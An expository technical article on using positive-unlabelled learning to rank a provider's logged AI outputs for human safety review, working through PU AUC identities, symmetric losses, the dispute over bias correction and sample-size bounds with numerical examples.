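# Positive-unlabelled learning for ranking harmful AI outputs: when unlabelled logs help

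## Ranking logged outputs when only a few harmful ones are confirmed

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier to tell two classes, positives and negatives, apart using labelled examples of only the positives. The rest of the training data is an unlabelled mixture of both classes. The term dates from the early 2000s, according to the survey by Bekker and Davis (2018), *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. The method suits fields that rarely record negatives. A medical record, for example, lists the diseases a doctor has found but seldom the ones the patient does not have. Recent work, such as *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), applies the method to AI safety.

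Suppose an AI provider has 50 confirmed cases, which are outputs its staff have checked and found harmful, and a log of 5 million outputs that nobody has judged. Harmful outputs are the positives and benign ones the negatives. The provider's review team can read 1,000 outputs a day, so reading the whole log would take 5,000 working days. The share of outputs in the log that are harmful is called the class prior, written π. The provider does not know π, but suppose it is one in a thousand. The log then holds about 5,000 harmful outputs, and a team that reads at random finds one a day on average. If a ranker put 100 harmful outputs in the first 1,000, the team would find 100 in a day.

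### Why the log is not a set of benign examples

An output can lack a verdict because it is benign, or because it is harmful and nobody has caught it. An easy approach is to treat every output without a verdict as benign and train an ordinary classifier. Bekker and Davis call this the most naive assumption available, but note that people often make it because it lets them use standard software.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, counted the positives hidden in an unlabelled set. Their known positives were 2,453 records from TCDB, a specialised database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. Their unlabelled set was 4,906 records picked at random from SwissProt, a general protein database, after they had removed the records already in TCDB. A manual check found that 348 of the unlabelled records, about 7%, belonged in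 TCDB. The aim was to find proteins that TCDB lacked, so treating the unlabelled set as negative would have mislabelled the records they were looking for. Similarly, if the provider treats its unlabelled outputs as benign, it will mislabel the harmful ones its reviewers are trying to find.

Treating unlabelled outputs as harmless especially distorts yes-or-no verdicts. A classifier trained to separate the 50 confirmed cases from the rest of the log estimates the probability that an output has been confirmed as harmful, rather than the probability that it is harmful. If the log contains 5,000 harmful outputs and staff confirmed 50 of them at random, even a certainly harmful output has only a 1% probability of being confirmed. A classifier that requires a probability above one half would therefore never label an output harmful. The provider could correct the estimates by dividing them by that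 1%, but calculating it requires knowing how many outputs are harmful. Bekker and Davis explain that the data alone cannot settle this, because few labels may mean that harm is rare or that few people have looked for it.

None of this changes the order of the scores. An output with a 1% chance of being a confirmed case still ranks above one with a 0.2% chance, and the review team needs only the order. Methods that optimise a ranking do not determine a decision boundary, which Xie and Li acknowledge as a limitation of their own algorithm in *Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization without Guessing Labels of Unlabeled Data* (2018). This hardly matters for this provider, because its review budget already sets the cutoff at the top thousand outputs.

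### How to measure a ranking

Suppose a ranker has scored seven outputs, and reviewers later find three harmful and four benign. We can go down the list from the highest score and record, after each output, the share of all harmful outputs seen so far (the true positive rate) and the share of all benign outputs seen so far (the false positive rate).

| Score | Verdict | True positive rate | False positive rate |
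|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | harmful | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | benign | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | harmful | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | benign | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | harmful | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | benign | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | benign | 1 | 1 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a random harmful output scores above a random benign one, with ties counting one half. Three harmful and four benign outputs make 12 pairs. The harmful output at 0.9 scores above all four benign ones, the one at 0.7 above three and the one at 0.4 above two. That is 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A ranker that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

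If each of the four benign outputs appeared a thousand times, the rates in the table and the AUC would not change. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) states more generally that neither the AUC nor the scorer that maximises it depends on the class prior, though the number of harmful outputs in a day's reading does. Since 1,000 outputs are only the top 0.02% of the log, most of the curve describes outputs the team will never reach. Some researchers therefore prefer a partial AUC, restricted to the lowest false positive rates.

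The best possible ranking has a known form. The likelihood ratio of an output x is

Λ(x) = p(x | harmful) / p(x | benign),

or how much more probable the output is among harmful outputs than among benign ones. If some feature occurs in 2% of harmful outputs and 0.01% of benign ones, an output with that feature, and nothing else to go on, has a ratio of 200. The probability that it is harmful follows from Bayes' rule:

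Pr(harmful | x) = πΛ(x) / (πΛ(x) + 1 − π).

With π at one in a thousand this comes to about 17%, and with π at one in a hundred, about 67%. The probability depends heavily on the class prior π, but for any fixed π it rises with Λ, so sorting by probability and sorting by likelihood ratio give the same list. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, to show that this list is optimal. If the hypothesis being tested is that an output is benign, the lemma implies that, at each false positive rate, no other test catches a larger share of the harmful outputs than the one based on the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio's ROC curve is therefore never below any other scorer's.

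The provider has no confirmed benign outputs, so it cannot compute the AUC on its own data. It can compute the PU AUC, the probability that a random confirmed case scores above a random item from the unlabelled log. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this the proxy AUC and use it to choose between trained models without any labelled negatives.

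### Where the confirmed cases come from

PU data can arise in two ways. In the one-log scheme, staff confirm some of the harmful outputs in a single log, and the rest of that log is the unlabelled data. In the two-sample, or case-control, scheme, the confirmed cases come from one source and the unlabelled log is a separate random draw from all traffic. *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk, 2023) illustrates the one-log scheme with a poll that asks drivers whether they text at the wheel. Those who say yes are labelled positives, and those who say no are unlabelled because they may be lying. The paper's two-sample example combines a hospital's file on patients with one disease and a general population database.

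The schemes differ in what is left in the log. Let c be the share of harmful outputs that staff have confirmed. Under the one-log scheme the confirmed ones leave the log, and the harmful share of what remains falls from π to

π(1 − c) / (1 − cπ).

Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk plot an example in which half of all items are positive. When c is 0.1, the formula gives a remaining share of 47%, and the two kinds of unlabelled data look almost the same. When c is 0.9, the share falls to 9%, which violates the assumption in two-sample algorithms that the unlabelled data has the same make-up as the traffic. Wang and colleagues found that these algorithms lose much of their accuracy on one-log data unless someone adapts them, and complained that published comparisons usually ignore this. The difference is tiny for the provider. With 50 of 5,000 harmful outputs confirmed, the harmful share goes from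 1 in 1,000 in the full log to 0.99 in 1,000 in the unlabelled part.

Much more hangs on *which* harmful outputs get confirmed. The labelling propensity e(x) is the probability that a harmful output with features x becomes a confirmed case. Most PU methods assume that it is the same for all of them:

e(x) = Pr(confirmed | harmful, x) = c for every x.

Elkan and Noto named this the "selected completely at random" assumption. Under it, the 50 confirmed cases are a fair sample of all the harmful outputs in the traffic. If it fails, the confirmed cases follow the distribution of harmful outputs multiplied by e(x)/c. This over-represents the kinds of harm that people notice easily, and a ranker learns to look for those. The two-sample scheme usually assumes that the labelled set is a random draw from the positives, but the mathematics cannot show whether a provider's file of complaints or test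 results is such a draw.

### Early methods

Many early PU algorithms first find some unlabelled items that are almost surely negative, then train an ordinary classifier on those items and the labelled positives. One version hides a few labelled positives in the unlabelled set as "spies", trains a rough classifier, and treats only the unlabelled items that score below every spy as negative. Bekker and Davis explain that these methods assume the classes are well separated and the unlabelled positives resemble the labelled ones.

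Elkan and Noto replaced the search for safe negatives with a probability model. They showed that if the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, the probability that an item is labelled equals c times the probability that it is positive, where c is the fraction of positives that are labelled. A classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled items is therefore wrong only by a constant factor, so it can rank items without correction. They also proposed estimating c by averaging the classifier's output over held-out labelled positives. In a synthetic test where the true value was 0.2, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.1928. The derivation of this estimate assumes that a labelled item's features make it certain that the item is positive, which is a strong requirement where harmful and benign outputs look alike.

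In 2011, Sundararajan and colleagues at Yahoo proposed learning the ranking directly. Their patent is Sellamanickam, Selvaraj and Garg (2012), *Pairwise Ranking-Based Classifier* (the first author appears under either of his names). The program pairs every labelled positive with every unlabelled item and adjusts its scores so that the positive in each pair scores higher. The provider's data would yield 250 million such pairs. The number of wrongly ordered pairs is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, so training uses a surrogate loss, a more tractable function of t, the positive's score minus the unlabelled item's. One surrogate loss in the patent is max(0, 1 − t), which is zero once the positive leads by at least one point.

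This method treats all unlabelled items as negatives, including the harmful ones. Sakai, Niu and Sugiyama (2017), in *Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization based on Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, objected that the result is biased unless the class prior π is small, and proposed a correction that uses π. Xie and Li replied that no correction is necessary for the AUC itself.

For yes-or-no classification the correction does matter. du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014), start from the ordinary error rate,

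R = π · FNR + (1 − π) · FPR,

where FNR is the share of harmful outputs the classifier misses and FPR the share of benign outputs it flags. Nobody can measure FPR without benign examples. But the share of *all* traffic that the classifier flags is q = π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π) · FPR, and substituting this gives

R = 2π · FNR + q − π.

The confirmed cases can be used to estimate FNR and the log to estimate q, so the error rate can be estimated without labelled negatives, but it still depends on the prior π. If an estimate π̂ is used in place of π, training gives missed harm a weight of 2π̂ − π and false alarms a weight of 1 − π. If the true prior is 0.1% and the provider guesses 0.05%, the weight on missed harm is zero, and flagging nothing minimises the training error. If the provider guesses 0.2%, the weight is three times what it should be. Du Plessis and colleagues conclude that small priors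 make PU classification hard, and the prior for harm in AI traffic is presumably small.

They also found that common convex surrogate losses, which are easy to minimise, add an unwanted penalty that can shift the decision boundary. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) avoided this problem by using different losses for the positive and unlabelled examples, and matched the earlier method's accuracy with much less computation.

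Semi-supervised learning also uses unlabelled data, but it normally starts with some labelled negatives, and many of its methods assume that similar items share a label. Sakai and colleagues consider this assumption rarely satisfied in practice. It seems doubtful for AI outputs, because a dangerous answer about a medicine can differ from a safe one only in the dose. The 2014 and 2015 estimators do not need this assumption, but they do depend on how the positives were chosen. A provider can at least investigate that, since it knows something about how its 50 cases were found.

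The provider could also leave the log out of training and rank outputs by their resemblance to the 50 confirmed cases. Including the log can add information about ordinary traffic, so that the ranker does not treat features common to all outputs as signs of harm. When does this improve the ranking, if nobody knows how common harm is? And do the necessary conditions hold for safety traffic, where people notice some harms more readily than others, the data in use may differ from the training data (distribution shift), and some users try to make harmful outputs look harmless?

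## Why a ranker can be trained without knowing how common harm is

Xie and Li proved that a provider can train a ranker for high AUC without knowing the class prior π. When a ranker learns to score confirmed cases above everything in the unlabelled log, some of its training pairs contain two harmful outputs. These pairs move every ranker's PU AUC towards one half in the same proportion, so the ranker with the highest PU AUC also has the highest AUC.

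### From PU AUC to AUC

Draw one confirmed case and one log item at random. With probability 1 − π the log item is benign, and the confirmed case scores above it with a probability equal to the AUC. With probability π the log item is harmful. If the confirmed cases are a fair sample of the harmful outputs, both members of such a pair come from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to score higher, so the confirmed case comes out on top half the time, counting ties as one half. Adding the two possibilities gives

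PU AUC = (1 − π) · AUC + π/2.

A ranker puts the confirmed case first in half of the pairs where both outputs are harmful, no matter how good the ranker is. This is true of a ranker that sorts outputs by length and of one that detects harm perfectly.

The seven scored outputs in the earlier table can be used to check the formula. If they are the whole log, π is 3/7. Each harmful output is compared with all seven, including itself, because the two draws are independent and may pick the same output, which counts as a tie. The harmful output scored 0.9 gets 6.5 points out of 7, the one scored 0.7 gets 4.5 and the one scored 0.4 gets 2.5, for a total of 13.5 out of 21, or 0.643. The AUC was 0.75, so the formula also gives 4/7 × 0.75 + 3/14 = 0.643.

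The next table applies the formula to the provider's traffic, where one output in a thousand is harmful, and to a log where one in five is. An earlier filter that kept only suspicious outputs could produce the second log.

| AUC | PU AUC at π = 0.001 | PU AUC at π = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.8996 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.7997 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The rankers are in the same order in both columns, so a provider can pick the best one by its PU AUC without knowing which column applies. It needs π only to recover the true AUC. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) gives the formula for this, AUC = (PU AUC − π/2) / (1 − π), and shows that the PU AUC understates the AUC of any ranker that does better than chance.

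The formula also holds for the one-log scheme, where π is the harmful share of what remains after the confirmed cases are removed. Choosing a ranker doesn't require knowing π, so the difference between the two schemes does not affect the choice. These results describe averages over all traffic. With only 50 confirmed cases, the measured PU AUC will also contain sampling error, which the next section covers.

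### When some confirmed cases are wrong

Reviewers make mistakes, so a few of the 50 confirmed cases may be benign. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, proved a more general result that covers this. Take two sets of outputs, A and B, in which the harmful shares are θ_A and θ_B, with θ_A the larger. Let AUC_AB be the probability that a random item from A scores above a random item from B. There are three possibilities for a pair:

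- The item from A is harmful and the item from B is benign. This has probability θ_A(1 − θ_B), and A's item scores higher with probability AUC.
- The item from A is benign and the item from B is harmful. This has probability (1 − θ_A)θ_B, and A's item scores higher with probability 1 − AUC.
- Both are harmful or both are benign, and A's item scores higher with probability 1/2.

Adding these up and rearranging gives

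AUC_AB − 1/2 = (θ_A − θ_B) · (AUC − 1/2).

The ranker's margin over chance is multiplied by θ_A − θ_B, so the order of rankers stays the same as long as that factor is positive. Setting θ_A to 1 and θ_B to π gives the PU formula again. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gave an equivalent result three years before Xie and Li, and listed PU learning as a special case.

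Suppose that 5 of the provider's 50 confirmed cases are benign. Then θ_A is 0.9, the factor is 0.899, and a true AUC of 0.9 is measured as 0.8596, instead of the 0.8996 it would be without the mistakes. The five wrong verdicts weaken the signal a hundred times as much as the 5,000 harmful outputs in the log do, because they make up a tenth of the confirmed cases, while the harmful outputs make up only a thousandth of the log. It therefore makes more sense for the provider to recheck its confirmed cases than to search the log for harmful outputs to remove.

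If the two sets contained equal shares of harm, the factor would be zero and there would be nothing to learn from comparing them. When the shares differ, contamination increases the amount of data needed. Xie and colleagues derive an error bound proportional to 1/(θ_A − θ_B).

The theorem assumes that the wrongly confirmed outputs are a fair sample of benign traffic, and they probably are not. A reviewer is more likely to mistake a chemistry lesson than a cake recipe for weapons advice. If all five mistakes were chemistry lessons, the ranker would learn to score chemistry lessons highly, and the formula would not apply.

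The same reasoning extends to logs without any confirmed cases of harm. Xie, Liu and Li (2023), in *AUC Optimization from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets*, train a ranker on several unlabelled sets knowing only their order by share of harm. For example, a provider might be confident that traffic from accounts it later banned contains more harm than ordinary traffic, even if it cannot estimate the share in either.

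### Adding outputs verified as benign

The provider may also have some outputs that reviewers have read and found benign. Write R for the probability that a pair is in the wrong order, so that the true risk R_PN is 1 − AUC. Comparing confirmed cases with the log gives the PU risk, and comparing the log with the verified benign outputs gives the negative-unlabelled risk, where "wrong order" means that the benign output scores higher:

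R_PU = (1 − π) · R_PN + π/2

R_NU = π · R_PN + (1 − π)/2.

When we add the two lines, π cancels:

R_PU + R_NU − 1/2 = R_PN.

With an AUC of 0.9 and π at 0.2, the two risks are 0.18 and 0.42. They add up to 0.60, and subtracting one half gives the true risk of 0.10. With π at 0.001, the risks are 0.1004 and 0.4996, which have the same sum. Xie and Li average this estimate with the direct comparison of confirmed harmful and verified benign outputs, so that training uses all three sets. *Quadruply Stochastic Gradients for Large Scale Nonlinear Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization* (Shi, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses the identity in a faster algorithm that draws one output from each of the three sets at every step.

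The identity is less useful when harm is rare. If one output in a thousand is harmful, the log and the benign set have almost the same distribution, so R_NU is close to one half for every ranker and is little help in choosing between them. The PU risk alone is already within 0.0005 of the true risk. The verified outputs must also be a fair sample of benign traffic, which is easier to get when harm is rare. If reviewers read 500 random items from the log, they can expect about 499 or 500 to be benign.

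### Why error rates are different

The ordinary error rate depends on π because it counts missed harm with weight π and false alarms with weight 1 − π. The balanced error rate, (FNR + FPR)/2, gives both the same weight. If a classifier treats the whole log as benign, its apparent false positive rate is the share of the log that it flags, (1 − π) · FPR + π(1 − FNR). Putting this in place of the FPR gives

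balanced error on PU data = (1 − π) · (balanced error) + π/2,

which has the same form as the formula for the AUC. This is no coincidence. Menon and colleagues show that the AUC is, up to a fixed rescaling, the average balanced error over a range of cutoffs. They also prove that no other weighting of the two error rates keeps this straight-line relation under arbitrary contamination.

Unlike the full AUC, the partial AUC can't be maximized without knowing π. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute it from confirmed cases and a log, but the method needs π to find the score at which the false positive rate reaches, say, 1%. This is less of a problem than it might seem for a team that reads only the top of the list, because the likelihood ratio catches the most harm at every false positive rate, so a ranker with the best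 possible AUC would also have the best partial AUC. In practice all rankers fall short of that, and among them a higher AUC doesn't guarantee a higher partial AUC.

### The dispute over bias

Sakai and colleagues, who consider the uncorrected ranker biased, and Xie and Li, who do not, are each right about a different quantity.

Let ℓ(t) be the surrogate loss, where t is, as before, the confirmed case's lead in score. The average loss over PU pairs splits up in the same way as the PU AUC:

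L_PU = (1 − π) · L_PN + π · L_PP.

Here L_PN is the average loss over pairs of one harmful and one benign output, and L_PP the average over pairs of two harmful ones. Sakai and colleagues solve for the part they want:

L_PN = (L_PU − π · L_PP) / (1 − π).

The provider can estimate L_PU and L_PP from its two data sets, but it must also supply π. Sakai and colleagues assume π is known in their theory and would use an estimate in practice. Xie and Li object that π is hard to estimate when labels are few. They also consider the estimate unnecessary, because L_PP is a constant and subtracting a constant cannot change which ranker is best.

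L_PP is indeed constant if ℓ is the zero-one loss, which simply counts wrongly ordered pairs, and this is the loss in Xie and Li's proof. But for their algorithm they switched to the squared loss, (1 − t)². If s and s′ are the scores of two random harmful outputs, their difference averages zero and its square averages twice the variance, so that

L_PP = E[(1 − (s − s′))²] = 1 + 2 · Var(s).

This is not a constant, and minimising it pushes the scores of harmful outputs together, which a high AUC does not require. The objection therefore applies to the method Xie and Li trained, though not to their theorem.

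A made-up example shows that the difference can matter. Suppose there are only two rankers to choose from. Ranker 1 gives every harmful output a score of 0.5, a fifth of benign outputs a score of 1, and the remaining benign outputs a score of 0. Ranker 2 gives half the harmful outputs a score of 2, the other half 0.5, and all benign outputs 0.

| | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.8 | 1 |
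| Squared loss, harmful–benign pairs (L_PN) | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Squared loss, harmful–harmful pairs (L_PP) | 1 | 2.125 |
| PU loss at π = 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.925 |
| PU loss at π = 0.001 | 0.6504 | 0.6265 |

Ranker 2 is perfect, and the squared loss would select it if benign outputs were labelled. When one output in five is harmful, the PU version of the loss selects Ranker 1 instead, because Ranker 2 spreads out the scores of harmful outputs. Subtracting π · L_PP, as Sakai and colleagues propose, makes the loss select Ranker 2. When one output in a thousand is harmful, the uncorrected loss already selects Ranker 2, because the unwanted L_PP term has a weight of only π = 0.001. If the provider overestimates π, the correction subtracts too much and rewards rankers for spreading out the scores of harmful outputs.

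### Losses that need no correction

There is also a way to avoid the problem at any π. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, showed that the loss only has to be symmetric, meaning that

ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) = K for every t,

where K is a constant. (Sugiyama was also one of Sakai's co-authors.) When we draw two harmful outputs at random, each order of drawing them is equally likely. One order gives a loss of ℓ(t) and the other ℓ(−t), so the average is K/2 regardless of the scores. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᵗ), is symmetric with K = 1. In the example above it gives an L_PP of exactly one half for both rankers, and it selects Ranker 2 at every π below 1.

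Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved this for two contaminated sets in general. With a symmetric loss, the extra terms in the contaminated objective add up to a constant, whereas with other losses they vary with the ranker, and removing them requires knowing what share of each set is harmful. This result closed a gap that predated the dispute. According to *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), Menon and colleagues had proved their result for the zero-one loss but run their experiments with the squared loss, without comparing losses.

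The table compares some common losses. The third and fourth columns show whether ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) stays the same when the scores of two harmful outputs move apart. The last column shows whether the loss is AUC-consistent, meaning that minimising it gives the best possible AUC if the model can assign any score to any output.

| Loss | ℓ(t) | Sum at t = 0 | Sum at t = 2 | Convex | AUC-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
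| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + eᵗ) | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| Unhinged | 1 − t | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 2 | 3 | yes | no |
| Logistic | log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 1.39 | 2.25 | yes | yes |
| Squared | (1 − t)² | 2 | 10 | yes | yes |

A symmetric loss that never goes below zero cannot be convex, so training may settle on a poor solution. The unhinged loss is convex but has no lower limit, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that it did poorly with deeper networks. They proposed a compromise, the barrier hinge loss, which is convex, is symmetric within a chosen interval and rises steeply outside it. The ordinary hinge loss, which appears in the Yahoo patent, is also symmetric when two scores differ by no more than one point, so its harmful–harmful term stays constant until the ranker scores two harmful outputs more than one point apart.

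The sigmoid loss has since become a common way to train without π. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) use it for this reason in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, where they describe π as difficult or impossible to estimate. They add that a slightly modified objective also avoids π for asymmetric losses.

### What a flexible enough model would learn

The bias also disappears, even with the squared loss, if the model can represent any scoring rule and has unlimited data. Training on PU pairs is an ordinary ranking problem in which the confirmed cases form one class and the log the other. An AUC-consistent loss leads to the best order for that problem, which sorts outputs by how much more probable they are among the confirmed cases than in the log. Let p_P be the distribution of harmful outputs, p_N that of benign ones and p_U that of the log. In terms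 of the likelihood ratio Λ = p_P/p_N, the ratio for the PU problem is

p_P(x) / p_U(x) = Λ(x) / (πΛ(x) + 1 − π).

For any π below 1, this ratio increases with Λ, so both ratios put the outputs in the same order. Menon and colleagues prove the corresponding result for contaminated labels in general, also assuming the model is rich enough.

The order stays the same in theory, but the top of the list is easier to learn when harm is rare. With π at 0.001, outputs with likelihood ratios of 20 and 200 have PU ratios of about 20 and 167, which are easy to tell apart. With π at 0.2, the PU ratios are about 4.2 and 4.9, because the PU ratio can never exceed 1/π, and a ranker would need far more data to learn which output ranks higher.

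Real rankers fall between the two-ranker example and the unlimited model. A large neural network can represent very many scoring rules, but 50 confirmed cases are too few to identify the best one. The dispute hardly matters for this provider because the disputed term has a weight of one in a thousand. If the provider trained on a filtered log in which a fifth of the outputs were harmful, it would have good reason to use a symmetric loss.

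### What "no distributional assumptions" still assumes

Xie and Li write that their estimate works "without any distributional assumptions", by which they mean the assumptions about similarity and separation that older methods made. Their proof still depends on where the data come from.

One requirement is that the confirmed cases are a random selection of the harmful outputs. Suppose that half of all harmful outputs are insults, which users report, and half are subtle medical errors, which nobody reports, so all the confirmed cases are insults. An insult detector that puts insults at the top and scatters the medical errors randomly among the benign outputs has a true AUC of 0.75. A perfect ranker that puts all harmful outputs above all benign ones, with insults and medical errors mixed at random, has a true AUC of 1. At π = 0.001, the insult detector has a PU AUC of 0.99975 and the perfect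 ranker 0.9995, so the provider would choose the wrong one. Under random selection, a confirmed case would have an even chance of outranking a random harmful output from the log, but here a ranker can raise that chance by putting insults above medical errors. The problem remains even when harm is rare. Pairs of two harmful outputs then matter little, but the remaining pairs compare benign outputs only with insults, and so contain no information about medical errors. Kumagai and colleagues say that real data seldom satisfy the random-selection assumption, citing security blocklists, which tend to contain the well-known kinds of attack.

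Harmful outputs in the log must also look like the confirmed cases. This condition can fail even if staff chose the cases at random. For example, staff may have chosen them last year from the outputs of an older model with a different writing style, while the log comes from the current model. A ranker could then reach a PU AUC of 1 by recognising the old style, without learning anything about harm.

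Finally, the log must resemble the traffic on which the provider will use the ranker. The proportion of harmful outputs, π, can differ because the AUC does not depend on it, but a change in the content of harmful or benign outputs can make the ranking worse. For example, if the provider launches a coding assistant, benign outputs about killing processes and exploiting caches may become common. A ranker trained on a log with few such outputs has had little chance to learn that they are harmless.

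## How much the unlabelled log reduces error, and where the gain stops

With only 50 confirmed cases, any ranker the provider trains will have sampling error. How much the log reduces that error depends on what the provider would use instead. If the provider would otherwise rank outputs by their similarity to the confirmed cases, even a small log can change the ranking completely. If it would otherwise train on outputs that reviewers have verified as benign, the log mainly reduces how much reviewers have to read. In both cases, the error bounds for the AUC improve little once the log is about ten times as large as the set of confirmed cases.

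### Compared with ranking by similarity

Without an unlabelled log, a ranker can learn only what confirmed harmful cases look like. It gives high scores to the kinds of output that are common among them, which amounts to sorting by p(x | harmful) and is called one-class classification. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) point out in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that this method assumes p(x | benign) is constant, meaning that benign outputs are spread evenly over everything a harmful output can look like. If so, the denominator of the likelihood ratio Λ is the same for every output, and sorting by the numerator, p(x | harmful), gives the best ranking.

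Suppose there are only three kinds of output:

| Kind of output | Share of harmful outputs | Share of benign outputs | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Code | 30% | 29.9% | 1.003 |
| Laboratory protocols | 20% | 0.1% | 200 |

A one-class ranker puts everyday advice first because half of the confirmed cases are of that kind. Its AUC is 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Sorting by Λ reverses the order and gives an AUC of 0.63. More confirmed cases would not help the one-class ranker, since its AUC is 0.37 even when it is given the exact shares of harmful outputs.

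The provider's log would contain about 6,000 laboratory protocols, 1,000 of them harmful. A team that read 1,000 of the protocols would find about 167 harmful outputs, whereas 1,000 items of everyday advice contain fewer than one on average. A sample of 500 log items would be enough to reveal the mistake, because about 350 would be advice and at most a few would be laboratory protocols. The ranker could then learn that advice is common throughout the log.

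Whether benign outputs are evenly spread depends on how the ranker represents them. A good representation can make one-class ranking work tolerably well, but the confirmed cases alone are not enough to tell whether it does.

Blanchard and colleagues studied yes-or-no classification with a fixed limit on one of the two error rates. In their setting the labelled examples are normal items and the aim is to find novel ones, so their labelled class corresponds to the provider's confirmed cases. They show that the log can stand in for benign outputs here as it does in ranking, because the best tests also depend on the likelihood ratio. They also show what happens with limited data. If the provider fixes the share of harm it is willing to miss, the classifier's false positive rate exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most a constant times

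(1/(1 − π)) · (ε_P + ε_U), where ε_P = √((V log n_P + log(1/δ)) / n_P)

and ε_U is the same expression with n_U. Here V measures how flexible the classifiers are, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Both terms shrink to zero as the two data sets grow, whatever the benign outputs look like. One-class classification has no such guarantee. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, had presented an earlier version of this work under the subtitle "Unlabeled data definitely help".

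The benefit is smaller when both classes have labels. According to Blanchard and colleagues, unlabelled data then typically have at most a slight effect on error bounds.

### How large a log is enough

Xie and colleagues proved a bound for ranking that does not require knowing π to train the ranker. Let the excess error be the amount by which the trained ranker's AUC falls short of the best AUC that any ranker of the same type could reach. With probability at least 1 − δ,

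excess error ≤ (h / (1 − π)) · √(1/n_P + 1/n_U),

where h depends on δ and the type of model but not on the amount of data.

The proof has three steps. First, training selects the ranker with the best measured PU AUC, so it can choose a worse ranker only if measurement errors make that ranker score higher. The PU AUC lost by a wrong choice is therefore at most twice the largest measurement error for any ranker. Second, a general theorem limits that error to a multiple of the square root. Third, differences in PU AUC are smaller than differences in AUC by a factor of 1 − π, so the bound is divided by 1 − π to convert it back to AUC. This raises the bound by about 0.1% when one output in a thousand is harmful and by 25% when one in five is. The conversion fails for the squared loss, whose harmful–harmful term is not constant, although Xie and colleagues list that loss as an example.

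The table gives the value of the square root for several amounts of data.

| Log items (n_U) | 50 confirmed cases | 100 confirmed cases | 200 confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.173 | 0.158 |
| 500 | 0.148 | 0.110 | 0.084 |
| 5,000 | 0.142 | 0.101 | 0.072 |
| no limit | 0.1414 | 0.100 | 0.071 |

With 50 confirmed cases, increasing the log from 50 to 500 items lowers the bound by 26%. Increasing it further, even to infinity, lowers the bound by at most another 5%. Doubling the confirmed cases to 100 while keeping the log at 500 items lowers the bound by 26%. 100 confirmed cases and 100 log items give the same bound as 50 confirmed cases and an infinite log.

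The ratio of the two sample sizes determines how much a larger log can still lower the bound. If the log is m times as large as the set of confirmed cases, the bound is √(1 + 1/m) times its limit. That is 5% above the limit at m = 10 and 0.5% above it at m = 100. The provider's log is 100,000 times as large as its set of confirmed cases.

The 250 million pairs give so little information because they are not independent. Each confirmed case appears in 5 million of them. With an infinite log, the provider would know exactly what share of the log each confirmed case outranks, and the measured PU AUC would be the average of these 50 shares. If their standard deviation is 0.15, the average has a standard error of 0.15/√50, or 0.021, which only more confirmed cases can reduce.

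These upper bounds don't prove that more data always help, because the error can rise while its bound falls. The bound is also very loose. At 95% confidence, h is at least 13.6, so even with an infinite log the provider's bound is at least 1.9. This guarantees nothing, because an AUC can't fall short by more than 1. Guaranteeing an excess error below 0.1 would take more than 18,000 confirmed cases. The table is therefore useful for comparing amounts of data, but it doesn't predict the provider's AUC.

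The bound also assumes that the confirmed cases are a fair sample of harmful outputs. In their work on biased labels, Kumagai and colleagues analyse a method that corrects for unequal labelling probabilities. Their error terms grow in proportion to 1/δ, where δ here is the lowest labelling probability they allow. With 50 confirmed cases and δ at 0.1, replacing one case could change the average loss over PU pairs by up to 0.2, compared with 0.02 if no correction were needed.

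### A bound that stops improving sooner

Sakai and colleagues proved a similar bound for their corrected ranking loss, assuming that π is known. Their first theorem states that a ranker's true share of wrongly ordered pairs is at most its measured corrected loss plus a constant times

1 / ((1 − π)√min(n_P, n_U)) + π / ((1 − π)√n_P).

The log's size, n_U, appears only in the minimum of n_P and n_U. When n_P is 50, this minimum stops growing once the log has 50 items, so a log of 5 million gives the same sampling term as a log of 50. Xie and colleagues' bound falls by 29% over the same range.

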